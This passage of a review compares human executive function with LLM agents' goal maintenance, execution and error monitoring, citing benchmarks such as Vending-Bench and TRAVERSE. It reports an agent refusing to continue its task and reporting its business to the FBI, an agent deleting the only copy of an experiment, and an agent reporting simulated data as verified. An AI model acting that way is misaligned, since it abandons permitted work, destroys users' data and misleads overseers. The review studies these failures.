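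Some people keep reading from the same side even though they can explain what the signs mean. Duncan's team designed the test for patients with frontal lobe damage but also found goal neglect in a sample of the general population, as *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* reports. Duncan links goal neglect to general intelligence, so it is also part of the case for a single ability.

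Goal neglect does not fit Shallice and Burgess's explanation neatly. Their patients had trouble when nothing prompted them to act, whereas the plus or minus sign in the goal neglect task is a prompt. Remembering a rule and seeing a cue may therefore not be enough for a person to follow it.

### Holding one goal while pursuing another

Area 10, at the very front of the brain, may help people return to a main goal after a side task. Dreher, Koechlin and colleagues (2008), in *Damage to the Fronto-Polar Cortex Is Associated with Impaired Multitasking*, tested this with seven patients who had damage there and seven healthy people. Letters from the word "tablet" appeared one at a time, some in capitals. Participants judged whether each capital came straight after the previous capital in the spelling of "tablet". In the "delay" condition, they ignored the small letters in between. In the "multitasking"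 condition, they made similar judgements about the small letters, then returned to the capitals. In the "dual-task" condition, they switched between tasks but had no main task to return to.

The patients made more errors than the healthy people overall, but they were not disproportionately bad at multitasking. The main evidence that area 10 has a special role comes from the six patients with damage to it on the left. Those with more damage there made more multitasking errors, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation between damage and dual-task errors was 0.65, which was not statistically significant.

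With six patients and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that ranking them by damage and by errors gives the same order except for one swap between neighbours. A match at least that close would happen by chance about once in 120 times, and Dreher and colleagues had predicted the link for this area, so this is reasonable evidence that it exists. But they did not show that the link was stronger for multitasking than for dual-tasking, and with so few patients the difference between 0.94 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that returning to a goal is a separate ability.

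### Deferred tasks for language models

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of prospective memory for language models. In a simulated week, an agent has to keep up an ongoing activity while deciding whether any deferred task is due. Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight configurations. The best, a GPT-5.4 agent, had an F1 score of 65.1 percent. F1 penalises both missed tasks and unnecessary actions, so an agent would get about this score if it did two-thirds of the tasks that were due and a third of its actions were mistaken.

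Models can be much better at recalling information when asked than at acting on it unprompted. *TriggerBench* (2026) compared these two abilities, retrospective and prospective memory, using identical contexts. Leading models scored about 98 percent on retrospective memory with contexts of up to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but clearly worse on prospective memory. This resembles the split that Burgess and colleagues found. However, the prospective questions often required a model to notice a risk that nobody had asked it to watch for, so a model could fail because its world model did not predict the risk.

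*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) used simpler instructions, such as ending an answer with a set phrase. Across three models and more than 8,000 prompts, compliance fell by 2 to 21 percent when the model also had to solve a problem. It fell most for instructions that applied at the end of the answer, after the model had been working on something else. It hardly fell for instructions to avoid something, which apply from the first word.

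Engineers can also use a separate component for this job. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a store that holds an agent's pending intentions. With it, small language models beat the best published result for a large model on PM-Bench. This suggests that keeping track of intentions is causally separable from a model's other abilities, because adding a component improved it without enlarging the model.

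### Goal drift

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to deviate from its assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. The assigned goal might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund and the competing goal to maximise profit, with no purchase able to serve both.

In one experiment, the agents received news articles and emails that favoured the competing goal, which mostly tests resistance to persuasion. A second experiment comes closer to testing goal maintenance. The agents had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then notice this and return to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues varied the length of the profit phase and scored the ten steps after it from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift).

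All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right shares, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. In general, the agents were worse at selling shares that no longer fitted the goal than at buying ones that did.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift at each step as

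drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right shares − money in wrong shares) / total money

An agent with $80 in the right shares and $20 in the wrong ones would score 0.2.

The newer models showed almost no drift after 30 steps of pressure to change their goal. They also consistently recognised when a temporary goal had ended, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then pursued the main goal imperfectly. The models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. After a temporary phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. The others typically invested new money correctly but kept the wrong shares they had inherited.

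The size of the problem depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put patients in order, most of the models recovered fully from the same kind of takeover. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times and each emergency room experiment only five, so small differences between models mean little.

### Running a business for months

Long simulations are one possible test of goal maintenance. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It orders stock by email, sets prices and keeps notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and ended with $476.

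In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly thought that an order had arrived. When it could not stock the machine, it declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The program kept prompting it to continue its mission, but it kept refusing, claiming that no business existed. It had lost track of the state of the world, which is a failure of execution, and then abandoned a goal that it still remembered but wrongly took to be impossible.

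These collapses are a poor guide to the best current models. *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes delays and dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, in a competition between three agents over a simulated year.

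A low profit does not show that an agent lost its goal either. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five recent models each completed three runs, managing 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital of 40,000 yuan, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple program that followed fixed rules. It averaged about 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for the program and 92,000 to 148,000 for the other models. All five models chose a less profitable range of products than the program did, and some paid for too many visits or left machines empty. An agent could make these mistakes while pursuing profit throughout.

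### Memory, priority or instruction-following

An agent that drifts could have forgotten its goal, given something else priority, or failed to follow instructions in general.

Simple forgetting explains little of the drift in the trading experiments. The assigned goal stayed in the agent's context, but a lot of text separated it from the later decisions. Arike and colleagues tested whether this distance caused the drift by replacing the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case.

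Backlund and Petersson also argue that memory limits did not cause the collapses in their simulation. Across nine models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day the agent's memory filled up. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its memory was full, the correlation in their data is about 0.81. Their better evidence is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

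Priority explains more of the drift. During the profit phase, an agent's context fills up with examples of buying profitable shares, and it may continue the pattern despite its instructions. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text. Agents did worse afterwards when there was more of this text, and performance tended to fall most in the models that had drifted most in the original experiment. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, but the drift that newer models inherited from GPT-4o mini also fits this explanation. Continuing the pattern in this way is similar to a capture error, with the agent's own history in place of the unread emails.

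When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end of the run what their goal was, GPT-4o mini usually gave a goal different from the assigned one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it fully, which is closer to goal neglect in people.

General instruction-following is a poor predictor of drift. Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and a contradictory goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt and also resisted drift well. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often but drifted readily in other experiments. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models drifted less than Qwen did, even though they usually followed the user in this test. The test covers only how models handle conflicting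 instructions, which is one kind of instruction-following.

Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini often fell short of the goal until Menon and colleagues stated that the budget included shares the fund already held, and then it met the goal consistently. It had kept the goal in force but interpreted it differently from the researchers.

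## Carrying out a correct plan over many steps

An agent can keep pursuing its goal, have a sound plan and still make mistakes in carrying out the steps. Most tests can't distinguish these mistakes from bad planning, because the agent has to devise the plan as well as carry it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated execution from planning by giving language models the plan.

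### A running total

Their task resembles walking round a shop with someone else's list and keeping a running total of the prices. It has three steps:

1. The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99.
2. On each turn, it receives one or more of these words.
3. It looks up their numbers, adds them to its total and reports the new total.

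For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. If the next two words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total falls to −39.

The words are the plan, because they specify what to look up and in what order. The model doesn't have to generate or compare options, and it doesn't need facts from its training because the dictionary is in its context. It only has to execute the plan by carrying out each step and keeping track of the total.

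Sinha and colleagues gave the task to Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

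The researchers also tested the operations separately. With no running total to keep, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The main difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of the state while doing something else.

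A simpler state is easier to maintain. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the same Qwen3 models could keep a written counter that only went up by one at each step. Inserting blocks of other text disrupted the counter far more than it disrupted the models' processing of individual items. Execution itself may therefore have separable parts.

### From step accuracy to task length

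Suppose a model has the same probability p of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

pᴴ = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues call H the *horizon length*. It counts steps, so it does not translate directly into hours of human work. With s at 0.5, small differences in accuracy have large effects:

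| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and a horizon ten times as long. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent would look trivial on a test of single steps. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. A model that is 99 percent accurate per step can complete only 22 steps if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time.

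The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and their data contradict the first. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on its first turn but failed more than half the time within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy per turn below about 95.5 percent. They confirmed the decline by scoring each turn separately, counting an update as correct even if the previous total was wrong. Because accuracy falls as the task goes on, a horizon calculated from the first step will be too long.

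The calculated horizon can be too short because it assumes that mistakes are never corrected. A model that noticed a wrong total could add up all the words again, and people can undo many mistakes in ordinary tasks. The researchers' measure of task success counts a run as failed at its first error, even if the model later corrects it.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model's accuracy might fall because its context is getting longer or because the context contains its own mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the history had the same number of turns, so a longer context could not explain any difference in accuracy between them.

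The models in the main experiment did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length itself hurt their performance. They did worse still when the history contained more errors. This is *self-conditioning*, a language model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a long list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

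Larger models overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to it.

Other experiments have found similar effects. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that changing the correctness of a model's earlier answers changed the accuracy of its later ones, and that length had a separate effect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models using software tools repeated a failed request word for word in 19 percent of cases, although they had never written that request before seeing it fail. Most of the effect came from having the text of the request in the context, regardless of the error message's content.

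Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in the Qwen3 thinking models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for success rather than for continuing a text plausibly. Another is that the model's reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in its context, so it approached each turn afresh. Its new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

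Gemma3 models without this training still self-conditioned, even when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. The evidence that thinking removes the effect therefore comes from one family of models on one task. Menon and colleagues' experiments also suggest some caution, because newer agents did worse after taking over from one that had drifted. However, the newer agents inherited its bad investments as well as the record of its decisions.

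A simpler remedy is to show the model only its most recent turns. This helped a Gemma3 model stay accurate for more turns, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier ones. This remedy would not work for a task that needs an early detail again much later.

### How many steps in one turn

The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without writing out any working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. Thinking models could handle far more:

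| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 9,750 steps under the horizon formula, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to roughly one in 1,940. The figures are from 2025, and the developers have since released newer models, so the table probably understates what the best current systems can do.

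Numbers can be added in any order, so a model might learn to add many at once without working through the list. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with matrix multiplication, in which order matters. The results were similar. Models could not multiply even two matrices without writing out their working, but could multiply many more when they did.

Recent models still do worse as tasks get longer, at least on harder ones. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D worlds. On one set of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. The score fell less when the model ran in Codex CLI, a scaffold for writing software. Unlike the running total, this test does not isolate execution, so poor design by the model could also have contributed.

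### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The difference between planning and execution is central to a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with disks stacked on one of three pegs, from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Unlike the Tower of London, the puzzle has a simple rule that gives every move, so someone who knows the rule does not need to search.

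In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested thinking models on this and three other puzzles. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models started to write less working, even though they had plenty of room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a way that generalised to harder problems.

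In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiment mainly tested whether models would write out very long lists. In someone else's replication, a model had stopped partway through and wrote that this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, they produced it with high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He also pointed out that some of the other puzzles had no solution.

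Limits on answer length explain little of the models' collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so an eight-disk solution needs roughly 2,550, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write 64,000. He acknowledges that the models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests they stopped early without having to. He also acknowledges that he ran too few trials to draw strong conclusions. Writing a program that solves the puzzle is also weak evidence of planning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models may have memorised the solution.

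In a more informative experiment, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models an explicit procedure for solving the puzzle, but performance did not improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. If the models had failed because they lacked a plan, giving them one should have helped. Sinha and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to execution, while Shojaee and colleagues take the same result as evidence that the models are bad at following logical steps. The two teams largely agree about what went wrong but disagree about whether to call it a failure of reasoning.

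But a fixed chance of error at each move can't explain all the errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, yet went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for 10. If the model was following the shortest solution, it failed earlier on the same sequence of moves. The size of the puzzle seems to have affected the model's moves from the beginning.

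Another puzzle, River Crossing, probably exposes a different weakness. Several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and the rules forbid certain people from being together. Lawsen is right that the versions with six or more pairs are impossible, but the version with three pairs has an 11-move solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves, although it was nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi. The length of the solution cannot explain such an early failure. The model may have failed to find a solution, or it may have lost track of who could be with whom. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that its training data contained few examples of this puzzle.

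### Splitting the task and taking votes

If a model fails because it has to execute too many steps in a row, one remedy is to ask it for one step at a time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a new request to a language model for every move. Each request contains the current position but not the history, so earlier mistakes and a long context cannot affect the answer.

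Splitting the task is not enough, because a model that is 99 percent accurate would still make its first mistake after about 100 moves. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. It also discards responses with warning signs such as the wrong format, since these often contain other errors. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, and the chance of choosing the right one is

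P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Required lead (k) | Error rate per move | Chance of solving 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

One more vote can therefore turn a probable failure into near-certain success. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough. This is strong evidence that unreliable execution can be corrected from outside the model. But the researchers had defined what counts as a step, so MAKER didn't have to work out how to divide the problem.

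A model can also complete a task despite a long history. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that computed a checksum, a short code derived from a longer message, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The transcript in its context kept growing, although the researchers used repeated sampling to make the basic operations reliable.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

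Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gets a particular move right 40 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes before accepting it reduces the chance of getting that move right to 23 percent, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to about 2 percent.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves like this in Checkers Jumping, another of Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles. The player has to swap n red and n blue pieces in a row that has one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers gave the models the best strategy, so they only had to execute it. When the models made each move in isolation, they made almost no errors on most moves. But o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time once n reached 12, and GPT-5.2 did so at n = 15. On the Tower of Hanoi with up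 to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was never above 8 percent for any move, which helps to explain why voting worked so well there.

LEAD is a method for getting past the hard moves. The software first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if it is the same every time. If the answers differ, it prompts the model to predict eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It discards predictions that conflict with moves already made, then chooses the next move by vote. Predicting where a move leads can help the model detect a mistake.

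With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces of each colour (195 moves) in 76 percent of runs. Making every move in isolation had not worked with more than 11. LEAD succeeded less often with 12 pieces (56 percent) than with 13, which suggests that the particular moves a model has to make can matter as much as their number. Different models also struggled with largely different moves, so a team of models might do better than any one of them.

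The LEAD results make it harder to separate planning from execution. The models already had the right strategy, but looking ahead helped them follow it. Execution seems to use prediction at the hard moves, even if the easy moves don't require it.

A plan can also be correct but unsuitable for the system carrying it out. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) trained a small Llama model to add six-digit numbers, then gave it plans for adding seven-digit ones. One plan included intermediate seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably. The model did worse with this plan than when it tried to answer directly. A good planner therefore needs to know which steps the executor can do reliably.

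### Agents that depart from their own plans

In these experiments, researchers supplied the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow plans they have written themselves. They gave three language models simulated household tasks, website tasks and software repairs. Each agent wrote a plan, which stayed in its context while it chose one action at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out all the plan's identifiable steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between.

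On three of the four benchmarks, the agents usually did not keep to the structure of their plan. According to the paper's abstract, they did so in 22 to 45 percent of runs, although the paper's table includes one result of 12 percent. Longer plans were harder to follow. On the household tasks, the agents kept to 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven.

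The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. An agent that plans to search three cupboards for a mug and finds it in the first should skip the other two.

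Oota and colleagues then used software that enforced one kind of plan at a time. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded 48 percent of the time on the household tasks. Its success rate rose to 72 percent when the software enforced the kind of plan the model had chosen, and to 92 percent when the researchers imposed the most successful kind on every task. However, that kind involved trying several plans and picking the best outcome, which gave the agent more attempts. Imposing a single plan that the agent could not revise raised success only to 56 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from such things as revising the plan, dividing it into smaller goals or trying again, rather than from sticking to the original plan.

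Better plans did not reliably lead to more success. Another language model rated the plans' quality from 0 to 3, and on the household tasks its ratings had almost no correlation with whether the agent succeeded (at most 0.18). This is at most weak evidence that execution matters much more than planning, because most plans were rated highly, which left little variation in quality to explain the results, and the ratings may have missed flaws that mattered in practice.

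### People who struggle to make tea

Sinha and colleagues contrast language models with people, who they believe are quite reliable at a task once they have learned it, but they cite no evidence for this. Some people with brain damage struggle with familiar routines. In *action disorganisation syndrome*, a patient may leave out a step or do the steps in the wrong order. *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks* (Niki, Kumada and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of making tea. A person might open the tea canister but move on without spooning out any leaves, or repeat a step later because they did not register that it was complete.

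These patients seem to be the reverse of Owen and colleagues' frontal patients, who could reproduce a sequence of bead moves but had trouble solving the puzzle. This would be a double dissociation between planning and execution if both groups had taken both tests. But copying a few moves on a screen is very different from making tea, and patients with action disorganisation often have damage well beyond the frontal lobes. Some may also have lost their knowledge of the routine. A patient who no longer knows that the leaves go in before the water has lost the plan itself, so her mistakes do not show that she has trouble executing plans.

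Patients with damage to only the right frontal lobe make a different kind of mistake. They rarely leave out steps or confuse their order, but they use objects that the task doesn't require. Niki and colleagues asked one such patient to wrap a gift. The patient noticed a calligraphy set on the table and wrote out a list of gifts before wrapping the gift. No healthy participant did this. The patients showed no sign of finding their behaviour odd. Niki and colleagues suggest that they were following a plan that included the extra step, which would mean that the problem was in making the plan.

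The healthy participants' results support Sinha and colleagues' claim only for short tasks. Someone who makes one slip in every 100 steps would make a 20-step breakfast without a mistake 82 percent of the time and would seem reliable, but by the horizon formula she would have only an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Healthy people do make slips, such as answering emails when they had sat down to pay the bills.

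The surroundings also make everyday routines easier to carry out. Someone making tea can look in the pot to see whether it contains leaves, and Niki and colleagues cite evidence that arranging the necessary objects in advance reduces mistakes. A language model keeping a running total has the earlier words and its own answers in its context, but it can't detect a wrong total without adding up all the words again. To compare people and models fairly, researchers would have to give people the same dictionary and list of words, let them look back at the earlier words and their own answers, and count how many turns they completed before their first mistake.

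## Noticing errors and recovering from them

If the woman with the four errands notices that the pharmacy is locked, her monitoring has worked. To recover, she needs other parts of planning, because she has to think of another pharmacy, judge whether she can reach it before it closes, and walk there.

It is easy to leave monitoring out of a list of planning abilities, since a plan that goes well never needs it. But on a long task, it can matter more than accuracy. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and recovers from each mistake with probability r. Its chance of completing H steps is

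P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ᴴ

If r is 0, this is the calculation behind the horizon formula, in which one mistake ruins the task. For a task of 100 steps, it gives these chances of success:

| Accuracy per step | Never recovers | Recovers from half its mistakes | Recovers from 90% | Recovers from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% | 99% |

An agent that makes five times as many mistakes can therefore succeed more often, if it recovers from nine in ten of them and the other agent never recovers. The formula assumes that recovering takes no extra steps and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. It also leaves out timing, which matters because an agent can notice a mistake too late to fix it. If the woman notices at 4:35 that she forgot the parcel, the post office has already closed.

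### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by language-model agents. The agents worked through a computer's command line in 1,851 runs, repaired software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102.

Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people searched each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two's agreement on which step was the first mistake scored 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators of the biology runs could also see a language model's suggestions, which may have increased their agreement.

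After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of runs. In 38.5 percent, they never acknowledged the mistake in their written reasoning. Agents that noticed had usually just received an error message, and they caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven. About 84 percent of the failed software and command-line runs ended on a step that looked correct.

These figures don't cover the 43 percent of failed runs in which the annotators found no single mistake to blame. Rahman and colleagues also call their findings on recovery and detection "directional", because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may recover more often.

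### Noticing without repairing

AI agents that noticed their first mistake were hardly more likely to recover from it. In software repair, 76 percent recovered whether or not they had noticed. On command-line tasks, the recovery rate was 18 percent for agents that noticed and 16 percent for those that did not. This suggests that noticing a mistake and repairing it are separate abilities. But serious mistakes may be easier to notice and harder to repair, which could hide a benefit of noticing.

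Rahman and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two kinds of task to feedback. In software repair, a failing test can reveal a mistake the agent missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. Command-line tasks provide less of this feedback. If this explanation is right, agents rely partly on feedback from the environment to monitor their work.

However, an agent that corrects its code after a failed test would normally write that something had gone wrong, so the researchers would count it as having noticed. Some of the marked mistakes may instead have been harmless. Of the successful software runs, 44 percent contained a marked mistake, even though a mistake was supposed to lead away from every path to a solution. Researchers could test the feedback explanation by giving the same agents the same software tasks but hiding the test results.

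### One mistake after another

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. On command-line tasks, the rates were 5.3 and 58.1 percent.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread from step to step, but some runs may simply have been harder than others. Suppose that nine runs in ten have an error rate of 1 percent per step, the tenth has a rate of 50 percent, and no error ever causes another. Across all the runs, a step would still be wrong 43 percent of the time after an error and 3.6 percent after a correct step, a twelvefold difference. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence that errors cause more errors, because they inserted errors into a model's history and measured the effect.

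### Which mistakes come first

People located the mistakes, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted 6,967 of them from the software and command-line runs into 78 types in ten families. It also judged whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. A second model agreed with it moderately well on the family (0.66) and on whether the mistake was new (0.64), but poorly on the exact type (0.30).

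Action errors, such as invalid commands and repeats of an action that had already failed, were the most common type, at 45.1 percent. Planning errors made up 24.0 percent. Only 35 percent of action errors were fresh, compared with 46 percent of planning errors, but action errors were so common that they still accounted for more fresh errors, about 1,100 compared with 770. The first mistakes are better evidence that trouble tends to start with planning, because reasoning and planning errors together made up 46 percent of them and action errors made up 24 percent.

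The planning family is broader than planning in the narrow sense because it includes drifting off task and ignoring a constraint, which can be failures of goal maintenance. But failures of monitoring barely appear in the count. The model assigned no mistakes to the type described as never stepping back to reassess despite repeated failure, probably because only decisions that changed something counted as mistakes, and failing to check usually changes nothing.

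### Finding the mistake from outside

Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in another agent's run. They tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each type of run, the best model found the first mistake in 26.8 percent of software repair runs, 32.3 percent of command-line runs, and 63.2 percent of the much shorter biology runs.

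The models scored higher at judging whether a run contained any mistake, but the best results were only slightly better than those of a program that labelled every run faulty. On command-line tasks, the best F1 score, which penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms, was 88.2 percent. Such a program would have scored 85.7 percent, because 541 of the 721 runs contained a mistake. On software repair, the best model scored 69.9 percent and the program would have scored 67.5 percent.

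The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, on 1,904 of the labelled runs. They report that Scout, which has four billion parameters, located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger leading models. They also used it to choose between several attempts at the same task. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, this raised success from 81.8 percent for a single attempt to 90.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. The improvement on software repair was smaller, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent.

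Scout shows that engineers can improve error-checking without changing the agent, so this part of monitoring is causally separable. But Scout compared finished attempts, which is closer to evaluating options than to interrupting an agent that has just made an error. Rahman and colleagues propose using Scout during a run but did not test this.

How well a monitor works also depends on what it counts as an error. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, and the run still counted as solved. A separate safety check found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, and 54 percent of them were at steps labelled correct. A monitor that checks only for progress towards the goal would miss this kind of damage.

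### Two other studies of failed runs

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell sharply beyond a certain length, which differed between the four settings. A language model sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 40 (0.84). Planning errors and forgetting were the main problems.

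Much of the apparent conflict between this and the high share of action errors in TRAVERSE's source runs comes from differences in how errors are categorized. Wang, Bai and colleagues have no separate category for action errors, and they count choosing a wrong action as a "planning error". When an agent keeps clicking a button that doesn't work, they call it an accumulation of earlier errors, whereas Rahman and colleagues count repeating a failed action as a type of action error.

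In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs, each involving several agents, to see whether the agents had the information they needed to notice their mistakes. The original error typically occurred about 18 percent of the way through a run. In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the task failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

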